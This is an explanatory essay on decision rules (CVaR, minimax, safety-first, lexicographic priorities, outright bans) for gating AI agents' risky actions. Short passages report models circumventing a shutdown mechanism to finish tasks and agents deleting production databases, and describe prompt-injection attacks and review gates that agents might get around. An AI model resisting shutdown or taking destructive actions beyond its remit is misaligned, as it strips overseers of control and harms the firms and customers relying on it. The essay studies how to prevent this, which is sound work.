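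*Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* (Chen, 2026) defines time consistency to mean that if one plan will be no riskier than another at some later time, whatever happens before then, it should be no riskier now. A review system that recalculates CVaR at every step can violate this property, and may stop an agent partway through a job it should never have begun on those terms.

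One solution is to measure the risk of the whole job and track how much of the opponent's power remains. In the database example, the opponent uses its entire factor of 100 to turn a 1% chance of a fault into a certainty. It then has no power left to make the repair fail, so from that point the agent should minimise ordinary expected loss, and it attempts the repair as planned. Rigter and colleagues found that a planning method of this kind is needlessly cautious in situations to which the opponent gives no weight, because it plans for the worst case even though nothing there can raise the CVaR. They modified the method to choose, among the plans with the lowest CVaR, the one with the lowest expected cost. In tests on four planning problems, including driving routes based on real traffic data, this reduced expected cost without increasing CVaR.

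The alternative is to work backward from the last step, replacing each later decision with its measured risk. This makes the decisions consistent, but repeated CVaR compounds the caution. Applying a 1% CVaR at both steps of the database job gives the repair plan a risk of $500,000 at the start, although the chance of losing that much is 1 in 10,000. Chen works backward with a different formula, the entropic risk measure:

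risk = (1/γ) × log E[exp(γL)]

A larger γ gives large losses more weight. The measure is consistent over time but not coherent, because doubling a loss can far more than double the risk. If γ is 1 per $100,000, a 0.1% chance of losing $1 million counts as about $314,000, and the same chance of losing $2 million counts as about $1.3 million. A firm that fears ruin may want large losses to count this heavily. But with Pareto losses, the measure is infinite for every tail index, even where CVaR is finite, so the firm must cap the losses before using it.

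### The Actuarial Action Interface

In *Insuring Every Action* (2026), Chen turns this approach into a working system called the Actuarial Action Interface. It is a gate between an agent and its tools that charges each risky action against a fixed reserve budget, much as an insurer sets aside money for each policy. The agent has no passwords for the database or payment system and can only propose actions. The gate sorts each proposal into one of seven classes, each with a safe default that the operator chooses in advance:

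| Class | Example | Safe default |
|---|---|---|
| Read-only | Count the rows in a table | Run it |
| Additive write | Add a log entry | Run it |
| Small payment | Issue a coupon below a set cap | Run it |
| Modifying write | Update a row | Record the change without making it |
| Destructive | Delete a table | Log the proposal |
| Large payment | Issue a refund above the cap | Draft it for a person's approval |
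| External commitment | Email a customer | Send it to a person |

For the last four classes, the gate estimates how much riskier the action is than its safe default and adds a safety margin. If the remaining budget covers the total, the gate allows the action and deducts that total, even if no harm follows. Otherwise, it substitutes the safe default. Chen proves that actual losses will stay within the deducted amounts with a chosen probability, provided the estimates are high enough.

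Chen tested the gate on recorded database tasks, a simulated refund desk, and published records of agents serving retail and airline customers. The gate released half of the agents' authority, weighted by class and amount in most of these settings, only once the budget reached 289 units for refunds, 576 for retail, 1,014 for airlines and 6,457 for databases. Chen attributes this 22-fold spread to how hard the most serious actions in each setting are to reverse. However, the paper elsewhere puts the database figure above 8,000, the highest budget tested. The refund desk also had only five scenarios with invented losses, so the spread partly reflects the loss values Chen chose.

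In a live test, three language models worked on a real PostgreSQL database. One task was to retire a table that looked unused but that other parts of the system needed, and the other was to clear out old rows. With a budget of 500, the gate prevented every loss in all 30 runs. Deleting the table required a reserve of about 6,359, so this result was almost inevitable, but the runs do show that none of the models found a way around the gate. With a budget of 6,500, GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-5.4 mini each deleted the table in all five runs, and DeepSeek-V3.1 did so in two of five.

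A small increase in a budget like this can therefore abruptly change what an agent can do. In the recorded database tasks, no destructive action ran at a budget of 6,250, but at 6,500, 53% of the runs included one and the average loss rose from $227 to $947. An operator who raises the budget slightly to let routine work continue may also permit the action the gate was meant to stop.

Chen also found a weakness in pricing actions separately. The gate blocked a $500 refund but allowed ten $50 coupons, because each coupon was below the cap and needed no reserve. Chen fixed this by adding up the payments to each customer and pricing the total before any payment could run.

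### Trace-based underwriting

Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable*, use CVaR to price insurance for agents. They start from a trace, the log of an agent's actions during one task. Each action gets a score based on how far its damage could spread, how uncertain the agent is, when the action occurs, and how clearly the logs would show that the agent caused the harm. They multiply this by a score for irreversibility, so an action that changes nothing scores zero. The risk of the whole trace is

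0.60 × average score + 0.40 × CVaR of the worst 20% of scores

The second term keeps a long series of harmless steps from hiding one dangerous step. In the paper's worked example, an agent repairs a program that reads dates and then rewrites a production database. Eight of its ten actions score zero, the edit to the program scores 0.081, and the database change scores 0.621. The average score is 0.07, but the combined risk is 0.29, which the model converts into a 22% chance of failure. With $29,200 at stake, the expected loss is $6,453. Adding 30% of the CVaR of the worst 5% of losses, a small markup, and a fee brings the premium to $12,324.

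The example also shows that the result depends heavily on the size of the tail. The estimated chance of failure at the database change is 23%, so a rule that stops irreversible actions above 15% would block it. But that estimate uses the single highest score as the CVaR. The general formula averages the worst 20% of the nine scores so far, which gives a chance of about 14%, and the rule would allow the change.

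Xu and colleagues use CVaR in the risk score and the premium, but their main system uses expected loss to decide on reviews. It calls in a person when a review is expected to prevent more in claims than it costs. They took 1,000 real traces from coding agents, assigned customers and losses to them by rule, and tested the system on them. Reviewing 19% of the tasks cut the CVaR of the worst 5% of losses by 72%, to about $3,100. Stopping every use of a dangerous type of tool affected 26% of the tasks and left CVaR at about $5,000. More accurate premiums alone did not reduce CVaR, because insurance transfers a loss without preventing it. These results support combining the two measures, but they depend on the assigned losses, since no insurer has yet published a history of claims against agents.

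*Tail-risk-aware Agent Safety* (Pan, Tian and colleagues, 2026) uses a tail measure to control the agent directly. Before each step, the system samples possible results and averages the worst ones, giving more weight to the more severe. The step must fit within what remains of a risk budget for the whole task, so an early risk leaves less room for later ones. When attackers hid instructions in material read by an agent based on Llama 3 70B, the system cut their success rate from 45.5% to 14%, while the best competing defence tested on the same attacks cut it only to 34.5%. That is a large improvement, but a trivial breach and a ruinous one count equally towards the success rate, so it doesn't show whether the system prevents the rare, enormous losses that the tail measure was chosen to address.

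## The case for planning against the worst plausible case

A firm that follows a worst-case rule considers only the worst possible loss. The rule needs no probabilities, so it is useful when nobody knows them. CVaR approaches the same loss as it averages over a smaller fraction of the worst cases.

### Minimax and minimax regret

Suppose an agent finds that a database is corrupting customer records but cannot tell whether the cause is a software bug or a failing disk. It proposes to patch the software and keep the system running. If the disk is at fault, the patch will do nothing and the damage will reach $100,000. The firm could instead shut the system down for a day while someone investigates, which would cost $90,000 in lost sales whatever the cause.

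| Option | Loss if software bug | Loss if failing disk | Worst loss | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch and keep running | $0 | $100,000 | $100,000 | $10,000 |
| Shut down for a day | $90,000 | $90,000 | $90,000 | $90,000 |

Under minimax, the firm picks the option whose worst possible loss is smallest, so it shuts the system down. Philosophers usually count gains instead of losses and call the same rule maximin.

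The regret of an option is how much more it costs than the best option would have cost in the same circumstances. Under minimax regret, which the statistician Leonard Savage suggested, the firm picks the option whose largest regret is smallest. Shutting down costs $90,000 more than patching if the cause is a bug, and patching costs $10,000 more than shutting down if the cause is the disk, so the firm patches.

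A weakness of minimax regret is that the choice can depend on an option the firm rejects. Suppose the firm could also replace the disk. This would cost $5,000 if the disk is failing but $200,000 if there is a bug, because the bug would keep corrupting records. The best response to a failing disk now costs $5,000, so the largest regret from patching rises to $95,000, and the firm shuts the system down instead. An agent that writes its own list of options could therefore change the decision by adding a bad one, which it could not do under minimax.

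People also disagree about whether minimax or minimax regret is the cautious rule. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* describes a case from the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, in which a lake is dying for unknown reasons. Adding iron acetate might save the lake or do nothing, and would harm animals that drink the water. Minimax favours leaving the lake alone, since the worst outcome is to add the chemical and lose the lake anyway. Minimax regret favours adding it. Hansson thinks precaution means avoiding the worst outcome, while Chisholm and Clarke prefer minimax regret because it gives some weight to lost benefits. *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability* (Stewart, 2025) counts both rules as conservative.

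### When a guess should not decide

The best argument for worst-case planning concerns actions like the permissions change, which could cause a $50 million loss and costs $2 to review. An engineer who puts the chance of disaster at 1 in 10 million gets an expected loss of $5 and sends the change to review. A colleague who puts it at 1 in 100 million gets 50 cents and lets it run. Neither has evidence against the other's number, so the decision depends on who makes the estimate.

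If the change then destroyed every connected firm's data, "we guessed 1 in 100 million" would be a poor explanation to give those firms. The philosopher John Rawls's *A Theory of Justice* (1999) argues that people should distrust calculations based on very unreliable probability estimates, particularly when they must justify a fundamental decision to others.

One reply is that a person who has no idea which outcome is more likely should treat them all as equally likely. For the permissions change, that gives a 50% chance of disaster if the firm lists the outcomes as "disaster" and "no disaster", but 33% if it splits "no disaster" into "success" and "minor fault". Both numbers are far too high, and they differ only because the firm listed the outcomes differently.

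*Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* separates two reasons for pessimism. A person may lack precise probabilities and decide as if the true ones were unfavourable, or may think bad outcomes deserve extra weight even when the probabilities are known. Better data would remove the first reason, but a firm that could not survive a $50 million loss might still want to give that loss extra weight.

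### The Rawls–Gardiner conditions

Rawls was writing about people who must choose the principles of justice for their society without knowing what place they will have in it. He thought worst-case reasoning suited that choice but was not a good general guide to decisions under uncertainty. He gave three conditions that make it plausible: nobody has reliable probabilities, the person choosing cares little for gains beyond what the safe option guarantees, and the other options have outcomes the person could hardly accept. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner added that those outcomes must be realistic.

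| Condition | Deleting a production database | Emailing a customer to confirm a booking |
|---|---|---|
| No reliable probabilities | Met, if the firm has no record of how often the agent picks the wrong database | Not met, since the firm has sent thousands of such emails |
| Little to gain beyond the safe option | Met, since waiting for a person costs a short delay | Not met, since holding every email would make the agent nearly useless |
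| Intolerable outcome | Met, if the firm has no separate backup | Not met, since a mistake usually means an apology |
| Realistic threat | Met, since this has happened to other firms | Not met, since bankruptcy would take a far-fetched chain of events |

The PocketOS deletion meets all four conditions, given what the company knew at the time. A tested backup with another company would have made the outcome tolerable and the case for worst-case planning much weaker.

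The result depends on the particular action as well as the type of tool. An email confirming a booking fails the conditions, but one that sends the firm's entire customer list to an outsider could meet them. The permissions change is harder to classify because people can reasonably disagree about whether its worst outcome is realistic. If the change also closes a security hole, refusing it could also end in disaster, leaving the firm with no safe option.

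According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position*, Rawls later said the condition about probabilities mattered least. On that view, a firm with a fairly good estimate of p could still use worst-case reasoning for the deletion, because it gains so little by hurrying.

*There is no core to precaution* (2009) disputes Gardiner's claim that his principle matches people's intuitions about the central cases. It argues that various precautionary practices from navigation match those intuitions better, and that nobody can rank the practices from weak to strong.

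### A set of plausible probabilities

Pure minimax ignores what a firm knows about probabilities. A firm may be unable to say whether p is 1 in 10 million or 1 in a million, yet be sure that it is not 1 in 2. *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior* (Gilboa and Schmeidler, 1986) gives a rule for this situation. The person choosing calculates each option's expected value under every probability distribution that seems plausible, then judges the option by the lowest result, which for losses is the highest expected loss.

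One motivation for the rule is an experiment that Daniel Ellsberg proposed. One urn holds 50 black and 50 red balls, and another holds 100 black and red balls in an unknown mixture. People can win $100 by betting on the colour of a ball drawn at random. Many do not mind which colour they bet on, but prefer to bet on the urn with the known mixture. No single probability explains this, because black and red would both need a chance below 50% in the unknown urn. A range of probabilities can explain it. If someone thinks that anywhere from 30 to 70 of the balls in the unknown urn could be black, a bet on either colour could be worth as little as $30 on average, compared with $50 for the known urn.

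Gilboa and Schmeidler prove that a person chooses in this way exactly when their preferences meet certain conditions. Most are close to the standard ones, but the independence condition is weaker. A preference for one option over another must hold when both are mixed with the same certain outcome, but it may change if the added outcome is uncertain. This allows for hedging. Someone who tosses a fair coin to decide which colour to bet on in the unknown urn has exactly a 50% chance of winning, whatever the proportion of colours in the urn.

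The size of the set determines how cautious the rule is. Suppose a person could make the $50 million permissions change by hand for $200, with no risk of disaster:

| Plausible values of p | Highest expected loss if the agent acts | Who makes the change |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 million only | $5 | Agent |
| 1 in 100 million to 1 in 1 million | $50 | Agent |
| 1 in 1 billion to 1 in 100,000 | $500 | Person |
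| 1 in 10 billion to 1 in 1,000 | $50,000 | Person |
| Anything from 0 to 1 | $50 million | Person |

If the firm considers only one value of p, it is using ordinary expected loss, and if it considers every value from 0 to 1, it is using minimax. CVaR is a limited version in which the firm fixes in advance how far the probabilities can move. Here the firm only has to judge whether p could plausibly be higher than 1 in 250,000, rather than estimate p itself.

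### Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent

The examples so far involve disasters that someone has already thought of. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, design a theoretical agent that avoids disasters its designers never described. The agent learns to earn rewards. It has many world models, each of which predicts the results of its actions, and it weights each model by its probability given the evidence.

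At each step, the agent selects models in order of weight, largest first, until they cover more than a fraction β of its total belief. It scores each plan by its expected reward under whichever selected model is worst for that plan, then looks for the plan with the highest score. Suppose four models have weights of 70%, 26%, 3.9% and 0.1%, and only the last predicts a disaster. With β at 95%, the agent considers only the top two, so it ignores the predicted disaster. With β at 99.95%, it considers all four.

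An agent this pessimistic would rarely try anything new, so Cohen and Hutter give it a mentor, which could be a person or a policy known to be safe. The agent picks a world model and a model of the mentor at random, according to their weights, and estimates how well the mentor would do. The mentor chooses the action if that estimate exceeds the agent's own worst-case value by more than a random margin, or if the worst-case value is zero.

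Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as its mentor and that its chance of asking for help falls towards zero. They also prove a limit on disasters. For an event that has never happened, the probability that the agent will ever be the first to cause it is at most

(1 − β) / w

where w is the starting weight of a particular disaster model. That model matches the real world until the event happens, and then predicts zero reward forever. Until the event happens, no evidence can distinguish it from the true model, so the agent cannot learn to dismiss it. If β is high enough to keep this model in the set, any plan that causes the event has a worst-case value of zero. The agent then chooses another plan or asks the mentor.

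The proofs assume that the true world is among the agent's models, that the mentor's policy is among its models of the mentor, and that real rewards never fall below some positive minimum. The limit on disasters also requires that the agent's models include the disaster model, and that a program could detect the event within chosen limits on time and memory. This limit does not cover the mentor's own actions, so a reviewer who approves requests without considering them could still cause the disaster.

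The performance results put no limit on how long the agent could take to match its mentor. Cohen and Hutter also say that nobody could compute the agent's decisions except with a very simple set of models. Their work therefore proves that this kind of caution is possible in principle, but it doesn't provide a design for a review system.

### Harsanyi's objection

The economist John Harsanyi (1975), in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality*, imagines a New Yorker choosing between a tedious, badly paid job at home and an excellent one in Chicago. Taking the Chicago job means flying, and the plane might crash. Under a worst-case rule, the New Yorker must take the bad job, however unlikely a crash is and however much better the Chicago job is. Harsanyi adds that someone who followed the rule could never cross a street. The rule would also stop an AI agent from sending a booking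 confirmation if anyone could imagine a disaster that might follow.

Rawls accepts that the worst-case rule fails in many situations. In his example, one option pays either nothing or n dollars, and the other pays either 1/n dollars or $1. When n is 1,000, the rule favours the second option because it guarantees at least a tenth of a cent, even though the first could pay $1,000. The *Original Position* entry says this would be sensible if a person needed the guaranteed amount to survive. But Harsanyi could agree, because expected utility gives the same answer if survival is valuable enough.

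This supports his broader claim that worst-case planning gives sensible results only when maximising expected utility would do about as well. The database deletion seems to fit, since a firm using expected loss would also send it to a person for review. Worst-case planning makes a real difference only when the firm has no usable estimate of p, as with the permissions change.

Defenders reply that a sensible worst-case rule applies only to plausible possibilities. This reply handles the flight example well, because airlines have long safety records. The plausible probabilities of a crash are therefore all tiny, and the Chicago job can still be the better choice under Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule. Their rule also avoids Harsanyi's complaint that worst-case planning violates continuity, because it reduces to expected utility wherever the probabilities are known.

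The same reply could exclude the disasters that the rule was meant to prevent. The permissions change may be no more likely to end in disaster than a flight is to crash, so a firm that ignores every possibility below 1 in a million may ignore both. The difference is that the firm has good evidence about flights and almost none about the permissions change. The boundary should therefore depend on the quality of the evidence as well as the estimated probability.

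Cohen and Hutter's agent has this problem. If the disaster model starts with a weight of 1 in a million, β must be at least 99.999999% to guarantee that the agent's chance of causing the disaster is below about 1%. At that setting, the agent must also consider any other model with a weight above 1 in 100 million, however strange. A lower β would make the agent less timid but could remove the guarantee. Cohen and Hutter cite experiments by Gaskett in which extreme pessimism did more harm than good.

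### Who decides what is plausible?

A firm could ask experts which probabilities are plausible. *Aggregation of Multiple Prior Opinions* (Crès, Gilboa and Vieille, 2010) studies a decision maker and several experts who each have a set of plausible probabilities and all use the lowest-expected-value rule. It shows that a decision maker who meets a natural condition for respecting the experts' agreement will average their probabilities, using a range of possible weights for each expert.

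The decision then depends heavily on the choice of weights. Suppose one engineer thinks the chance of a $50 million disaster is at most 1 in a million, and another thinks it could be 1 in 10,000. Having a person make the change instead of the agent costs $200. If the firm gives the more worried engineer up to 10% of the weight, the highest expected loss is $545, so a person makes the change. If it gives that engineer at most 1%, the highest expected loss is about $100, so the agent makes the change.

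According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher David Resnik would judge plausibility by scientific arguments, such as whether something similar has happened before and whether the threat fits what people already know. A threat can then be plausible even if people think it almost impossible. A firm that cannot estimate p can still investigate plausibility in this way. An engineer could look for similar failures at other companies, or try to describe each step by which the permissions change would expose the data. But a disaster that has no precedent and that nobody can yet explain would probably fail this test.

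The people who decide which outcomes count as plausible may also have a stake in the answer. A team that needs the agent to finish its work has a reason to call a disaster far-fetched, and a security officer who would be blamed for one has a reason to count every possibility. The Basel rules leave a similar judgement to a bank's supervisor. A firm could likewise give the decision to someone who gains nothing from letting the agent proceed, and treat the worst outcome as plausible until that person is satisfied that it is not.

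## The case for ranking safety above every other goal

A firm that plans for the worst plausible case treats an unlikely disaster the same as a likely one. A safety-first rule takes likelihood into account, but people use the name "safety-first" for three different rules.

The economist A. D. Roy proposed in 1952 that investors should minimize the probability of disaster, meaning a return at or below some unacceptable level. In 1955 L. G. Telser suggested capping that probability and choosing the option with the highest expected return among those under the cap. Under a lexicographic rule, a firm picks the option with the lowest probability of disaster, as Roy would, and considers benefit only to choose between options that are exactly equally safe. Dictionaries order words the same way, using the second letter only when the first letters match.

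In *How's the Performance of the Optimized Portfolios by Safety-First Rules*, Ding and Lu compare Roy's and Telser's rules with one from S. Kataoka. Under Kataoka's rule, the investor fixes the probability that the return falls below a floor, then chooses the portfolio with the highest floor, which amounts to minimising value at risk. Ding and Lu show that the three rules select the same portfolio only in a special case.

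### Three actions under three rules

The rules also lead to different decisions on the refund, the bulk deletion and the permissions change. Suppose a loss of $1 million would close the firm and reviewers catch 90% of faults. Suppose also that the permissions change could cause a $10 million outage, refusing an action carries no risk, and each action is worth far more to the firm than a review costs.

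| Action | Chance of disaster if it runs | Chance after review | Roy's rule | Ceiling of 1 in 50,000 | Lexicographic rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer refund | None | None | No preference | Run | Run |
| Bulk deletion | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 | Refuse | Review | Refuse |
| Permissions change | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 100 million | Refuse | Run | Refuse |

Roy's rule gives no guidance on the refund, because a $50 loss cannot close the firm. The ceiling leads to the same three decisions as expected loss, but only at this level. With a ceiling of 1 in 200,000, the firm would have to refuse the deletion even after a review.

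The lexicographic rule sometimes favours acting over refusing. If the permissions change closes a security hole that has a 1-in-a-million chance of ruining the firm, the safest option is to make the change after a review.

### Roy's bound

Pav (2015), in *Safety Third*, quotes Roy's remark that a man seeking advice "will not be grateful for the suggestion that he maximise expected utility". Roy's alternative needs only two numbers, the average return μ and the standard deviation σ, which measures how far returns typically stray from the average. It starts from Chebyshev's inequality, which holds for any distribution with a finite standard deviation:

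P(|x − μ| ≥ kσ) ≤ 1/k²

For example, returns land two or more standard deviations from the average at most a quarter of the time. Let d be the disastrous return, with d below μ. It lies (μ − d)/σ standard deviations below the average, so that number can take the place of k. A return of d or less is only one way of landing that far from the average, so its probability cannot exceed the limit:

P(x ≤ d) ≤ (σ / (μ − d))²

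The investor makes this limit as small as possible by choosing the option with the highest (μ − d)/σ.

Suppose an agent earns a firm $50,000 a month on average, with a standard deviation of $20,000, and the firm would close if it lost $50,000 in a month. That loss is five standard deviations below the average, so its probability is at most 1/25, or 4%. If the firm reviewed more of the agent's actions, the average might fall to $30,000 and the standard deviation to $10,000. The same loss would then be eight standard deviations below the average, and its probability would be at most 1/64, or about 1.6%. Under Roy's rule, the firm chooses the extra reviews and gives up an average of $20,000 a month.

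Atwood, Watts and Helmers (1985), in *Safety-First Models Based on Sample Statistics*, call such limits quite conservative. If the agent's monthly results without the extra reviews followed a bell curve, the chance of losing $50,000 would be about 1 in 3.5 million instead of 4%. But an agent that earned $54,000 in 25 months out of 26 and lost $50,000 in the other would have the same average and standard deviation, and a 3.8% chance each month of closing the firm. People fear this pattern of steady gains and an occasional huge loss from agents, so the cautious 4% figure is the better guide here.

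Haley and Whiteman explain in *Generalized safety first and a new twist on portfolio performance* that the rule minimises an upper limit on the probability of ruin. This can lead to a strange choice. In an example from Pav, one investment returns 0.1% on average with a standard deviation of 1%. Another is identical except for a 1-in-10,000 chance of a 25% bonus. The bonus can only help, but it raises the standard deviation enough to lower the ratio from 0.1 to 0.0995 when d is zero, so an investor who relied on the ratio would turn the bonus down.

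Pav also notes that Roy's rule, like value at risk, does not limit how severe a disaster can be. Telser's ceiling and a lexicographic rule with one category of disaster have the same weakness. That may not matter to the owners of a firm that would close either way, but it matters to customers who could lose much more.

### What a ceiling allows

Arzac (1974), in *Utility Analysis of Chance-Constrained Portfolio Selection*, objects that under a fixed ceiling on risk, no gain, however large, can justify even a small increase beyond it. With a ceiling of 1 in 50,000, a firm must turn down an extra $1 million if taking it would bring the risk to 1 in 49,999. Yet the firm would accept a rise in risk from zero to 1 in 50,000 for one extra dollar of expected profit.

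A fixed ceiling on the probability of ruin violates the independence condition as well as continuity. In Arzac's example, an investor who accepts at most a 55% chance of ruin picks a portfolio with expected final wealth of 0.97. Tossing a coin between two other portfolios, with 35% and 75% chances of ruin, would give the same 55% risk and expected wealth just above 1. Arzac shows that someone who accepts the standard axioms, and cares only about expected wealth and the probability of ruin, must instead subtract a fixed penalty for ruin, which is ordinary expected loss with a lump sum added for disaster.

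### No exchange rate between safety and benefit

A lexicographic rule keeps independence and drops only continuity, so no fixed penalty for disaster can reproduce it. If a $10,000 gain must never justify an extra 1-in-a-million chance of disaster, the penalty has to be at least $10 billion. For an extra chance of 1 in a billion, it has to be at least $10 trillion. With any finite penalty, the gain would still justify some smaller risk. An infinite penalty fails too, because a 1% chance and a 50% chance of disaster would both be infinitely bad. A firm using this rule therefore needs separate scores for safety and benefit.

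Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, work out what those scores must be when an agent acts in steps. They model this as a Markov decision process, in which the current state and the agent's action determine the probabilities of what happens next. They keep completeness, transitivity and independence, require continuity only among safe outcomes, and add two axioms. Under "Safety First", a gamble with any chance of the unsafe outcome is worse than every safe gamble. Under "Memorylessness", past events do not change how the agent ranks future ones, unless an event has ended the process and nothing later matters.

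Melvin Hausner had proved in 1954 that preferences without continuity correspond to a list of scores that the agent compares in order, but his theorem does not fix the length of the list. Shakerinava and colleagues prove that two scores are enough when there is one kind of unsafe outcome. A safe outcome scores 0 for safety and its usual value for benefit, while the unsafe outcome scores −1 and 0. A plan with a 10% chance of disaster therefore has an average safety score of −0.1. For a plan with several steps, the benefit score is

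(chance that the remaining steps are safe) × (reward now) + γ × (benefit score of the remaining steps)

where γ sets how much later rewards count. A reward that the agent collects today is therefore worth less if it leads to danger tomorrow.

In the paper's example, an agent has four moves. Leaving a green, red or blue state carries a 10% chance of disaster, and grey states give a reward R. From the green state, the agent goes left because it is safer, even though this means giving up a high reward on the right. From the red state, both directions are equally safe, so it goes right to collect more reward. The chance of staying safe is 90% after leaving one risky state and 81% after leaving two, so no value of R could make the agent prefer a route with two risky moves to a route with one.

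Shakerinava and colleagues also prove that, in models with a finite number of states, an agent with lexicographic scores has a fixed policy that is best from every starting point. Under a ceiling, the best policy may involve random choices and depend on where the agent began. However, the proof doesn't directly cover the case that motivates the paper, because it requires every score to give later events less weight, and their two-score safety model gives a later disaster full weight. They also say a strict order suits only goals that people cannot trade off, which may be less common in practice.

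### The argument from shutdown instructions

In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) argue that safe AI needs strict priorities. Their main example is an instruction to shut down. They want an agent that never blocks a shutdown that a person has ordered or causes one that nobody ordered. They also want its preferences about shutting down to be independent of its preferences about its task.

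Because of this independence, the agent's total score is a shutdown score plus a task score. Benavoli and colleagues prove that the agent can then obey in both situations only if the shutdown score depends on the instruction. One solution is to give the agent a bonus for following the instruction, with the bonus larger than anything it could gain by disobeying.

A fixed bonus for obeying a shutdown instruction can fail when tasks accumulate. Suppose the bonus is 100 and each task is worth 10. If ignoring the instruction would let the agent finish nine more tasks, it would gain only 90, so it obeys. With eleven more tasks it would gain 110, so it ignores the instruction. An infinite bonus would make all obedient plans equally good and leave the agent unable to choose between tasks. Benavoli and colleagues therefore score obedience and the task separately and rank obedience first, so that no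 number of tasks can outweigh the instruction. Likewise, if the penalty for bypassing a reviewer is finite, a long enough queue of work can outweigh it.

Instructing an agent to put safety first may not be enough to make it do so. Benavoli and colleagues cite experiments in which models including Grok 4, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes circumvented a shutdown mechanism to finish a task. The system prompt contains the developer's standing instructions and should outrank a user's messages, yet most models resisted shutdown more often when the instruction to allow it was placed there.

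The argument assumes a form of utilitarianism in which the agent aims to satisfy human preferences as fully as possible. It also assumes that the agent maximises expected utility and updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule. Safety needs strict priority only if the agent's potential gain from disobeying is unlimited. If the agent can complete at most 1,000 tasks worth 10 each, a bonus of 10,001 for obeying is enough.

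The independence condition is also debatable, because whether people want an autopilot to shut down depends on whether somebody else can fly the plane. Benavoli and colleagues answer that a qualified pilot can take over, and that other systems can switch to a fail-safe state. They concede that strict priorities are harder to apply when the consequences are uncertain. Driving always carries some chance of killing someone, so an agent that gave "do not kill" strict priority might refuse to drive to get coffee. The permissions change is more like driving than shutdown, because nobody can be sure it is harmless.

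### Why keep a fixed order?

Defenders of ranking safety first think convenience is the wrong kind of reason to risk a disaster. PocketOS gained from the agent's speed, while car rental firms and their customers bore much of the harm. If a firm adds gains and losses together, enough small conveniences for one group can outweigh a catastrophe for another.

Probe International's *Probability Times Consequence* (1986) gives the example of a life insurance policy that pays out only 99 times in 100. According to the essay, this would not solve the buyer's problem, which is that an unacceptable outcome is possible at all. But people buy insurance even though no insurer is certain to pay. The example supports giving disaster a very large weight more clearly than it supports refusing to weigh it against other goals.

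Another complaint is that expected utility can justify only a small sacrifice to prevent a rare catastrophe. Ayres and Sandilya (1986), in *Catastrophe avoidance and risk aversion*, show that the largest sacrifice it can justify falls in proportion to the catastrophe's probability. A firm with a 1-in-10,000 chance of losing everything it values can justify giving up at most 0.01% of that value to remove the risk. Defenders of expected loss would say that this is the right amount.

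A fixed order also makes it harder for people to trade safety away in small steps. Suppose a team asks to drop one kind of review, which would save $5,000 a year. The team estimates that this would raise the yearly chance of a $50 million disaster by 1 in 100,000, an expected cost of $500 a year. A firm using expected loss agrees. After 100 such requests, the firm saves $500,000 a year at an apparent expected cost of $50,000. But if the team has underestimated each risk by a factor of 20, the changes add 2 percentage points to the yearly chance of disaster, an expected cost of $1 million a year. Under a lexicographic rule, the firm would have refused the first request.

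A ceiling would eventually stop the requests, but the team could then ask the firm to raise it. According to Arzac, supporters of ceilings accept that the level may depend on its cost in expected wealth. A strict ranking rules out trading safety for wealth, but the team could still claim that dropping a review wouldn't affect safety. If the firm believed this, it would decide based on the savings.

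### When a tiny difference decides

The practical drawback of a strict order is that an arbitrarily small difference in safety determines the choice. Suppose a firm can make the permissions change in two ways. One takes a minute and has a 1 in 10,000,000 chance of disaster. The other takes a week, costs $50,000 and has a 1 in 10,000,001 chance. Under a lexicographic rule, the firm must spend the $50,000 to reduce the risk by about 1 in 100 trillion. Nobody could measure that difference, so errors in the estimates would determine which option the firm chose. Benefit would rarely matter, because two risky options almost never have exactly the same estimated chance of disaster.

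The firm could treat two options as equally safe if their risks differ by less than a chosen margin. Shakerinava and colleagues cite a 2015 algorithm by Wray and colleagues that gives each goal this kind of slack. But with a margin of 1 in a million, a team could propose a series of changes that each add slightly less risk than that. If the firm compared each change only with the previous one, it would accept them all. Comparing every change with the safest option available would prevent this, but the margin would then be a ceiling on extra risk, which the team could ask the firm to raise.

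## The case for forbidding some actions outright

A team can argue about the number in any margin or ceiling on risk. A hard prohibition leaves no such number, because the system refuses any action on the firm's list before anyone estimates p, L or the benefit.

### A ban compared with a very large penalty

Suppose a firm never wants its agent to send customer records to an outside server. The firm could value the loss from a leak at $1 billion and review a transfer only when the expected loss exceeds the $2 cost of a review. If the agent then estimates the chance of a leak at 1 in a billion, the expected loss is $1, and the transfer goes ahead without review. A ban would block the transfer regardless of the agent's estimate.

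A ban also differs from a lexicographic rule. If leaving a security hole open would be more dangerous than making the permissions change, a lexicographic rule favours the change, but a ban on permissions changes still blocks it. The philosopher Robert Nozick drew this distinction in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), where he called such limits side constraints. A side constraint against violating someone's rights applies even when one violation would prevent several by other people. Likewise, an agent banned from deleting backups may not delete one to stop another agent from deleting three.

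The ban holds only within the system, because whoever maintains the list of forbidden actions can still change it. Existing lists differ widely in who maintains them.

### Five existing lists

Anthropic forbids some actions outright through the hard deny rules in its coding agent, Claude Code, and the "hard constraints" on its Claude models. OpenAI, which makes the GPT models, publishes its prohibitions in its Model Spec. Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act (2024) bans certain practices. The Global Call for AI Red Lines (2025) is a petition for an international agreement.

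| List | Who wrote it | What it mainly bans | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code's hard deny rules | Anthropic, plus firms and users who add their own | An action, such as sending secrets outside the firm | Anthropic, the firm and, within limits, the user |
| Claude's hard constraints | Anthropic | Contributing to an outcome, such as a bioweapons attack | Anthropic |
| Model Spec red lines and root rules | OpenAI | Uses, such as mass surveillance, and some model behaviour | OpenAI |
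| Article 5 | EU legislators | Uses, such as social scoring | EU legislators |
| Global Call | Its organisers and signatories | Uses and AI behaviour, still to be negotiated | Governments |

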